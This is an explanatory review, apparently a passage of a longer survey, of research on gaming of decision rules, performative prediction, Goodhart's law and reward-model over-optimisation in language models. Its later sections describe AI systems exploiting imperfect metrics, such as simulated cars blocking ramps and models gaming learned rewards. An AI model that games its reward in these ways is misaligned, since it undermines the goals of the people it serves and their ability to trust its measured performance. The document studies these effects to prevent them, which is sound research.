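The researchers tested their method on spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Some features are hard for a spammer to change. For example, a message meant to spread a link to malware is useless without the link. The method classified spam more accurately than a standard one, even when people gamed the rule only a little and the researchers had partly misjudged how hard the features were to change.

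Many institutions instead keep their rules secret, as lenders do with credit-scoring formulas and some AI benchmark developers do with test questions. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) extends their model to people who must estimate an unpublished rule from the data they can observe.

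### When people improve instead

In Hardt and colleagues' game, nothing people do can make them better qualified, so every change is gaming. Real applicants can also improve. A pupil who studies for an exam gets a higher mark and also knows more. In a 2020 paper, John Miller, Milli and Hardt counted changing a feature as improvement if it also changes the outcome the institution cares about, and as gaming if it doesn't. They argued that an institution cannot design a rule to encourage improvement without working out which features cause the outcome. The correlation between books at home and school results doesn't show whether books are a cause, since it would look the same whether reading helps children or educated parents own more books.

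Even a feature that responds to real improvement can usually be raised in other ways. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied which kinds of effort a rule encourages. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to a pupil's exam mark and 2 to the homework mark. An hour of cheating in the exam adds 3 points to the exam mark only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark only. If the grade depends only on the exam, cheating raises it more than studying does. If the grade is the average of the two marks, an hour of studying adds 2 points to it and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying is the best choice whenever the exam counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade, even though the pupil could game either mark.

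*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can game, improve or do nothing. Gaming is cheaper than improving but may not work. Changing the score needed to pass affects who finds it worthwhile to act, but the relative cost and effectiveness of gaming and improving determine the overall pattern of responses. When improvement is expensive enough, everyone who acts chooses gaming. A school in that position would encourage more learning by offering cheap tutoring than by raising its pass mark.

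### Phones and payments in Nairobi

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya to test a rule designed to withstand gaming. Lending apps there score people by how they use their phones, and by one estimate 27% of adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Borrowers had begun to learn which habits raised their credit limits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid participants weekly based on it.

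In some weeks the app offered no reward for changing behaviour, so the researchers could see how people normally used their phones. In other weeks it paid people for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text they sent. Each US cent offered per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, but a cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people they called in those hours by only 0.5. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

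The researchers used these responses to estimate what it cost people to change each behaviour, and then built the costs into the rule. With one behaviour, the method chooses a constant w₀ and a weight w to minimise the average of

(y − w₀ − w(x + w/c))².

Here y is the payment a person should get, x is the person's normal behaviour and c measures how hard that behaviour is to change. The term w/c, which an ordinary rule leaves out, is how much the person will inflate the behaviour in response to the weight w.

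If c were the same for everyone, gaming would raise every score equally and the constant could cancel out the increase. The predictions would be as good as before, although people would have wasted effort. Gaming makes predictions worse when c differs between people, because a high score may then come from a high income or from a talent for gaming.

In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted from their phone use that they were high earners. Other versions rewarded them for appearing intelligent or very active on their phones. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an ordinary rule or a robust one, and either showed them the formula or kept it secret. The ordinary rule for income added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule paid nearly as much for calls but deducted only 0.107 cents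 per text, because texts were easy to manipulate.

The table shows the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error) across all three targets. Payments averaged about $3.

| Rule | Formula kept secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Robust | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule, which ignored gaming, increased the error by 23%. Moving from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one increased it by only 8%. A revised version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), reports a loss from disclosure of 23% for ordinary rules and 9.3% for robust ones, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

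The experiment provides little evidence about whether such rules are good enough to use. Phone behaviour explained only about 2% of the variation in income even when nobody had a reason to game it. The results for disclosed rules also come from fewer than 500 weekly observations. Participants had weeks rather than years to discover tricks, although the researchers partly made up for this by asking focus groups for the best ones and discussing them with everyone who joined.

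Few lenders could run hundreds of small experiments on their customers to measure the cost of gaming. Björkegren and colleagues therefore asked 177 people, including academics, research staff and American online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their answers correlated at 0.75 with the measured costs. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) reports a similar exercise with survey questions. For the income target, the researchers' model predicted an error of $3.88 for a disclosed ordinary rule, $3.64 for a robust rule based on the survey and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. The survey brought no benefit for the intelligence target, where the model predicted that gaming would do little harm.

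### Retraining round after round

Institutions more often wait for people to respond and then retrain. Björkegren and colleagues simulated an institution that retrained each round on the data from all earlier rounds. Its rule relied heavily on one easily manipulated behaviour, an example they chose to show how badly standard methods can fail.

| Rule | Average squared error after people respond |
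|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 8.4 |
| Retrained 3 times | 4.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 2.1 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 1.96 |
| Robust rule, no retraining | 1.94 |

Two rounds of retraining removed nearly all of the error, but only after the institution had made two sets of very bad decisions. When it used data from the latest round alone, the rule never settled, and the weight on the easily manipulated behaviour kept switching between high and low. Combining retraining with a robust rule worked well. A robust rule based on badly estimated costs had an error of 10.8, which two rounds of retraining cut to 2.5.

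*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general theory of such loops. A prediction is *performative* if it influences what it predicts, which can happen without gaming. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case in which the influence comes from people changing their features.

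In the theory, a model is a list of numbers θ, and D(θ) is the data that people produce when the institution uses that model. At each round the institution chooses the model that would have had the smallest average loss (a measure of error) on the latest data:

θ(next) = the θ′ that minimises the average loss on D(θ).

A *stable point* is a model that this step leaves unchanged. Once an institution reaches one, its data give it no reason to switch.

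Some retraining loops have no stable point. Suppose an institution predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever because the outcome jumps at one half. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace this observation to 1954 work on economic and election forecasts. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if an outcome between 0 and 1 changes continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true.

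The existence of a stable point does not mean that retraining will reach it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it will if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit to a given set of data, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. People must respond weakly enough that the curvature of the loss around each new best fit outweighs the shift in the data that the new fit causes.

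Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of the original. If it is 0.9, up to 35% may remain. At 1 or above, retraining never converges in some cases. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues found the same threshold for institutions that adjust a model in small steps instead of refitting it completely each time.

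### Stable but not best

A stable point is the best model for the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same arithmetic applies to lending. Suppose a group of borrowers repays 70% of the time when the lender forecasts 50%, and the repayment rate rises by one percentage point for every five points added to the forecast, because a higher forecast brings a lower interest rate. The lender's loss is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with repayment counted as 1 and default as 0.

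| Forecast | Actual repayment rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.186 |

The forecast of 75% comes exactly true, so it is stable, but the loss is smallest at 83%. The higher forecast is too optimistic, but it leads more people to repay, which makes their behaviour more predictable. A lender who started at 83% and kept retraining would see that only 77% had repaid and lower the forecast until it settled at 75%. This would bring the forecast closer to the actual repayment rate but increase the loss.

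Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing loss *learning*, which means predicting people as they are, and *steering*, which means changing people to make them easier to predict. Steering helps the borrowers in this example, but a platform could also use it to narrow people's tastes, so the smallest loss may not be the right goal either. The survey compares a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data an institution collects there never contradict its model. Those data also cannot show how people would have behaved under a different model.

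The gap between a stable model and the best one is often small. Perdomo and colleagues proved that when the loss has enough curvature and people respond weakly, every stable point lies close to the best model. In a traffic example by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, where forecasting a fast journey attracts drivers and slows traffic, the stable forecast is also the best one.

### When the model's influence is strong

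These guarantees require people to respond weakly, yet the position of a video on a page may affect how long people watch it more than its quality does. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, published in July, shows that retraining can still converge in such cases. Each outcome must contain some part that the model does not influence, which Hardt calls the *stable signal*. In the simplest version, the average outcome for an item is

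a × signal + b × f,

where f is the model's current prediction. For a video, the signal might be quality and the outcome watch time. The term b × f is there because the site gives more prominence to videos with higher predictions. The letter b measures this feedback and is not Perdomo's β.

The site retrains by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of d × f², which discourages large predictions. The result is

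f(next) = (a × signal + b × f) / (1 + d).

The predictions settle at a/(1 + d − b) times the signal whenever b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. The table shows the predictions as multiples of the signal, starting from zero, with a = 0.2.

| Round | b = 0.9, d = 0 | b = 1.2, d = 0 | b = 1.2, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 5.19 | 0.60 |
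| 20 | 1.76 | 37.3 | 0.66 |
| Limit | 2 | None | 0.67 |

With b = 0.9, the model's influence is more than four times as strong as the signal's, but the predictions still settle, at twice the signal. With b = 1.2, they grow without limit if there is no penalty, but a penalty of 0.5 makes them settle at 0.67 times the signal.

These limits may all differ from the signal, but a site that ranks videos only needs to get the order right. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and a starting prediction of 0, while another has a quality of 0.5 and a starting prediction of 2. With b = 1.2 and d = 0.5, the better video overtakes the worse one in the ninth round. Without the penalty it never does, because the feedback widens the worse video's lead faster than the signal can close it.

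Without the penalty, this loop has a stable point at a/(1 − b), or −1 times the signal. A site that used those predictions would put the worst videos first, and every prediction would match its data. Retraining moves the predictions away from that point unless they start exactly there. Stability alone therefore doesn't show that a ranking is good, even when the signal is exactly what the site wants.

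Hardt shows that rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round also works for positive feedback of any strength, as long as the first model is not the exact opposite of the signal. Stronger feedback requires more rounds.

Retraining no longer guarantees the correct order if feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Again with a = 0.2 and d = 0, a video with quality 1 and b = 0.9 settles at 2, while a better video with quality 1.5 and b = 0.5 settles at 0.6. Retraining converges for both, but the worse video ranks first because its watch time depends more on where the site puts it.

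The same mathematics applies to language models that developers train partly on text written by earlier models. If 10% of the data at each round is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth each round. If developers instead keep all the old data and 10% of each addition is fresh human text, halving the gap eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as they have already run. These calculations assume enough data to fit every model exactly.

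### Signals, goals and gaming

Whether retraining settles on a useful result depends on what the signal reflects. On a video site, watch time could reflect quality. It could also reflect people's readiness to watch an argument wherever it appears on the page, as critics of engagement ranking would expect. Retraining would then settle on a ranking that favors arguments. Its predictions would be accurate, and nothing in the watch-time data would suggest a problem.

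Hardt's result also leaves out many kinds of deliberate manipulation. In the basic model, a ranking can change how common each type of video is, but a video with given features always has the same signal. A producer who copies the features of good videos without making a good one breaks that assumption, as parents do when they buy books nobody will read. Producers may also differ in how easily they can do this, as people in Kenya did. The simulation in which retraining on the latest data never settled included such differences.

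## Proofs about pushing an imperfect metric, 2018–2026

In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant described four ways that pushing a metric can harm the goal. Researchers have since tried to prove when this harm is unavoidable, even if nobody games the metric. Most of their models involve an AI system that chooses a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, to maximize a metric.

### Attributes that the metric omits

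Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a goal with several attributes and a metric that counts only some of them. People want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. They proved that if the system settles into a stable state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on a counted attribute, raising the metric further.

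Their example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The metric counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit of each counted attribute and 7 of each omitted one, and no attribute can fall below zero.

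| Each counted attribute | Each omitted attribute | Metric | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

The goal improves until all four attributes are equal, then falls below its starting value. It falls by nearly 2 units over the last 1% of the metric, because near the limit a tiny gain in revenue and engagement quality requires a large loss of diversity and well-being.

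The floor at zero limits the damage here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the goal ends up below any chosen level. This requires that moving the world too far in any direction be impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less or costs more than the last. The condition fails if gains in the counted attributes can always offset the losses, as when a teacher's extra work on basic skills fully makes up for lost lessons in reasoning.

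Their remedy is to change the metric between rounds. At each check, the owners work out how much putting slightly more of the limited resources into each attribute would advance the goal. They include the attributes with the largest gains in the metric, run the system briefly and check again. In the example, the scarcest attributes are always the most valuable, so the metric should count revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5. Owners who check late and find those two at 6 should switch to diversity and well-being, or turn the system off.

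Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that updating the metric at each check advances the owners' goal if the system changes the world slowly between checks and never wastes resources. A system that could waste resources might wreck an attribute the metric omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, and the only safe choice would be to turn it off immediately. The owners don't have to keep community well-being in the metric permanently, but they must know when it has become scarce, and the researchers call it extremely challenging to measure.

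### Metrics that can never be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for metrics that need no such supervision. They call a metric *unhackable* if, for any two policies, the one that scores higher on the metric never scores lower on the goal.

A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A metric that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A metric that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It gives some jobs of different value the same score, but never scores a worse job above a better one.

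That changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the metric and 1 on the goal. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten averages 0.9 on the metric and 1.9 on the goal, so the worse robot now scores higher on the metric.

Skalse and colleagues called a metric unhackable if no change of policy can raise the metric while lowering the goal. They proved that when a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable metric must either rank all policies exactly as the goal does or be trivial, meaning that the metric or the goal gives every policy the same value. A policy's average score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the metric and the goal use different weights, some small change in those frequencies will raise one and lower the other. Considering only policies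 that already score well doesn't help, because they still leave room for small changes. If a system can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, a non-trivial unhackable metric always exists.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a reversal even if the difference is tiny or the system would never find the policies involved. It also counts cases where a low-scoring policy would be excellent for the goal, even if the system is unlikely to find that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. The proof rules out a perfect guarantee, but a hackable metric may still work well in practice.

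### Where the goal turns

A metric can work at first and then fail. For example, help desk staff might have an hour to give quick answers, which take 10 minutes each, and full answers, which take 20. The metric is the total number of answers, but customers benefit only from full ones.

Staff start with no answers, and the most direct way to raise the metric is to add full and quick answers in equal numbers. When they reach two of each, the hour is used up, the metric is 4 and the goal is 2. They can then raise the metric only by replacing each full answer with two quick ones. They end with six quick answers and no full ones, so the metric is 6 and the goal is back to zero.

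In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why pushing a metric can first help the goal and then harm it. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and the metric and the goal each increase fastest in some direction. If the angle between those directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the metric's direction at first improves both. But when the policy reaches a face of the solid, it must move along that face, and the new direction may lead away from the goal. Pushing the metric harder takes the policy across more faces, and each change of direction is another chance for progress on the goal to reverse.

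In the help desk example, the angle is 45 degrees. If a quick answer were worth more than half as much as a full one, the angle would be less than 18.4 degrees and the goal would keep rising along the face.

Karwowski and colleagues generated simulated tasks, such as crossing a small grid, and trained systems on metrics at various angles to the goal. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. This percentage depends on the tasks and metrics they sampled, so it is not an estimate for real systems.

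Their early-stopping rule uses an upper limit θ on the angle between the metric and the goal. Training should stop when

(gain in the metric) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the metric's vector of weights).

For the help desk, the metric gives each kind of answer a weight of 1, so the length is √2. With θ at 45 degrees, the right-hand side is 1. The metric gains 1.41 per unit of distance at first, but only 0.45 along the face. The rule therefore stops the system at two answers of each kind, where the goal is highest.

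The rule prevented every fall in the simulations, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any goal within the angle might fall, even if the actual goal would have kept rising. It also fails if the owners set θ too low.

### Light and heavy tails

When the metric is the goal plus random error, the result of pushing it depends on the error's *tail*, or how quickly larger errors become rarer. Suppose half of all candidates are good, with a goal value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. People keep only the candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. The table shows what share of the kept candidates are good for three kinds of error that are independent of the goal.

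| Threshold | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Exponential error (chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ) | Power-law error (chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, for x above 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A bad candidate needs an error one point larger than a good candidate does to pass. If the errors are normally distributed, a bad candidate's chance of passing falls relative to a good candidate's as the threshold rises, so raising the threshold keeps helping. If they are exponentially distributed, a bad candidate is always 2.7 times less likely to pass, so raising the threshold further doesn't help. If they follow a power law, one point hardly matters once the errors needed to pass are enormous, and selecting with a very high threshold is no better than choosing at random.

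*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The strong form can start early. If the goal is spread evenly over a fixed range and the metric's error follows a power law, then with a correlation of 0.9 between metric and goal, selecting fewer than about the top half of candidates is risky. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. If the goal also has a heavy tail, the harm can start much later, in one example only among roughly the top one in four million candidates. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the metric becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the top-scoring candidates.

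AI developers often try to limit errors by penalising a model's KL divergence from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty may not help when the error has a heavy tail. With the power-law error from the table, a model could behave as before almost all the time, but raise the chance of an output with an error above a million from one in a billion billion to one in 100,000. The average metric would rise by about 15, while the goal would hardly change. The divergence would be only 0.0003 nats, compared with 1.40 for picking the best of ten.

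If the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the goal without limit. To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two public reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for texts with extreme scores also found nothing that a model could exploit without a large penalty. Using the highest-scoring text it found 1% of the time would have required 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

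Even if a metric's error is light-tailed, selecting for extreme scores can fail when the error depends on true quality. Suppose the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only middling outputs have large errors. The highest scores can then go to middling outputs with large positive errors, and selecting them does not improve quality. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

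### Staying near ordinary behaviour

People usually choose a metric because it tracks the goal under ordinary conditions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built this into their definition of reward hacking. They start with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the metric and the goal to be positively correlated in the situations it produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system trained on the metric does worse on the goal than the base policy. Requiring only correlation is a much weaker test than Skalse's, since the metric may be badly wrong about situations that rarely arise under the base policy.

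In a traffic simulator, average speed was a good guide to commuting times when cars behaved normally. But a system trained to raise average speed made self-driving cars block the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while the cars trying to enter waited.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

goal gain ≥ (metric gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Both gains are measured in standard deviations, relative to the base policy, and r is the correlation. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the system has moved from the situations and actions that were common under the base policy. It is like KL divergence but penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. With r = 0.8, a metric gain of 3 and a divergence of 16, the bound guarantees that the goal has improved by at least 0.75. If the divergence is 36 instead, the bound is −0.75, so the goal may have fallen.

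The researchers therefore penalised this divergence during training. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions a model takes in each situation, but small differences in those actions can eventually lead to very different situations. For example, a system that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin each time may leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median score on the true goal in three simulators. Scores closer to zero are better, and those for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

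| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Metric, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Metric, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Metric, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

With the χ² penalty, policies optimized for flawed metrics outperformed the base policy in all three settings, and in traffic and glucose control they did nearly as well as policies optimized for the true goal. But the table reports results at the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true goal.

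### Catastrophe among many possible outcomes

A system that does worse on the intended goal need not be catastrophic. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, criticise earlier theorists for comparing systems with the best or worst possible result. A system can fall short of the best and still be useful, and people usually worry that AI will be indifferent to human wishes, not malicious. They propose comparing a system instead with what would happen without the AI and with a course of events unrelated to anything people want. If the first counts as 100 and the second as 0, a robot that breaks a vase might score 99.9, while one that undoes most of what people have built might score 10.

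In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the same researchers had used a similar scale to ask how much information a designer must give a very capable system to keep it safe. The system receives a metric that scores only outcomes. It knows which outcomes it can bring about and chooses the one with the highest score. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the metric must give safe outcomes the highest scores across many possible sets of outcomes. A random policy is fairly safe in this model because doing much damage takes skill.

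In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and each is attainable with probability p. The designer must supply at least D/p bits of information about what people want, where D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the system must be safe 90% of the time, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 8.5 bits, and the designer must supply at least 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte.

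Marklund and colleagues think the metric would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information. A megabyte would be easy to supply, but they think specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and the metric might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare among all those a capable system could bring about.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. This does not reduce the multiplier 1/p if all the outcomes in a group are attainable under the same conditions. Human values probably have more structure than that, since a simple principle such as not killing people rules out many dissimilar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues leave other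 kinds of generalisation to future work.

They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer supplies, some metric combined with low enough optimisation pressure will do better than a policy chosen without any information. The result assumes that some of the best policies chosen without information turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't give a safe level of pressure.

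### Limited pressure and realistic errors

No developer pushes a metric without limit. Training ends, penalties keep models near their starting points, and developers can cap the scores. Kwa and colleagues accept that a cap would prevent the failure they describe, and note that training might not find the bad policies even without one. Some of the other proofs rely on attributes that can get worse almost indefinitely, or on values that vary between outcomes without any pattern. A critic can therefore accept every theorem and still expect optimization of ordinary systems to stop well before it causes the damage the theorems describe.

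But the damage can start at moderate pressure. In the feed example, the goal peaks when the metric is at 71% of its maximum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* describes a simulated recommender whose designers underestimate how much its suggestions change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the best metric score scored only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the version that did best on the goal. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, an ordinary training run made the true score 25 times worse. Researchers chose these metrics to illustrate a problem, so the examples show that moderate pressure can do harm, not that it usually does.

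Limits on optimization pressure also have drawbacks. A trading system with capped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. In Karwowski's simulations, early stopping gave up much of the available reward. Developers who want more from a system will be tempted to loosen such limits, and they cannot tell from the metric alone when they have gone too far.

The objection is stronger against the catastrophe theorem because the theorem describes a system that fully maximises a fixed objective, whereas developers commonly stop training early and do not change the model after deploying it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such models do not explicitly maximise an objective once deployed, and call for research on whether they might behave as if they did.

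The theorem also does not cover an objective that people keep correcting, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives conditions under which a metric corrected by feedback is no longer hackable in Laidlaw's sense. Marklund and colleagues think continual correction should do better than a fixed objective, but whether it can prevent catastrophe is still open.

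## Over-optimising a learned reward, 2022–2026

Theorems can say when pushing a metric must eventually hurt the goal, for example when its errors have a heavy tail, but they don't tell a developer how far a particular reward model can be pushed. Measuring this with people is expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced them with another model. Other researchers have since adopted their method:

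1. Take a large reward model and treat its scores as the truth. This is the *gold model*.
2. Have a language model write pairs of answers to the same prompts, and record which answer in each pair the gold model scores higher.
3. Train a smaller reward model on these comparisons.
4. Optimise the language model against the smaller model's scores, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.
5. Score the resulting answers with the gold model as well.

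The gold score represents the goal and the smaller model's score is the metric, so researchers can track both. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), smaller models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and 100,000 comparisons.

### The rise and fall

As they optimised harder, the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose gold score they set at zero. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

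d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β log d).

In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which the score rises at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25 as illustrative values.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
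| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With these values, picking the best of ten samples already achieves 83% of the possible gain, and going past the peak to 1,000 samples reduces the gain by only 5%. A developer would have to use vastly more samples to lose the whole gain.

Under the reinforcement learning formula, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance instead of twice. The formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fitted worse.

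Both formulas were found by fitting data, not derived from a theory. However, the researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further against before the gold score began to fall. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved results, but training on the same ones four times did not.

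Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence worked no better than stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The larger of the two language models tested gained less from optimisation, having started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

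### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods, such as *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), skip the reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Because there is no separate score to exploit, one might expect over-optimisation to disappear.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that training directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent over-optimisation. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using DPO and two related methods, with seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. As a stand-in for true quality, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones. This share rose and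 then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Models with the most freedom to move reached their best results after only a quarter of the training data.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but so did a parabola in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to it. In DPO one network both learns the preferences and writes the answers, so a small language model is in effect a small reward model too. That would explain why the language model's size mattered here, even though Gao found that it hardly did. The smaller models also relied more on length as a sign of quality. Correcting for length during training did not remove over-optimisation,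 which suggests that the models were also exploiting other features.

### Asking several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one may not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting values, and compared three ways of combining their scores. In this invented example, one of the five models greatly overrates a bad answer:

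| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Good | 1.5 from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean picks the bad answer, and the two cautious rules pick the good one.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the gold model's labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation even with these noisy labels, whereas taking the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Combining the reward models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

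Reinforcement learning with several reward models also required a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which limited performance. A penalty may therefore be more useful with several reward models than Gao's experiments with single ones suggest.

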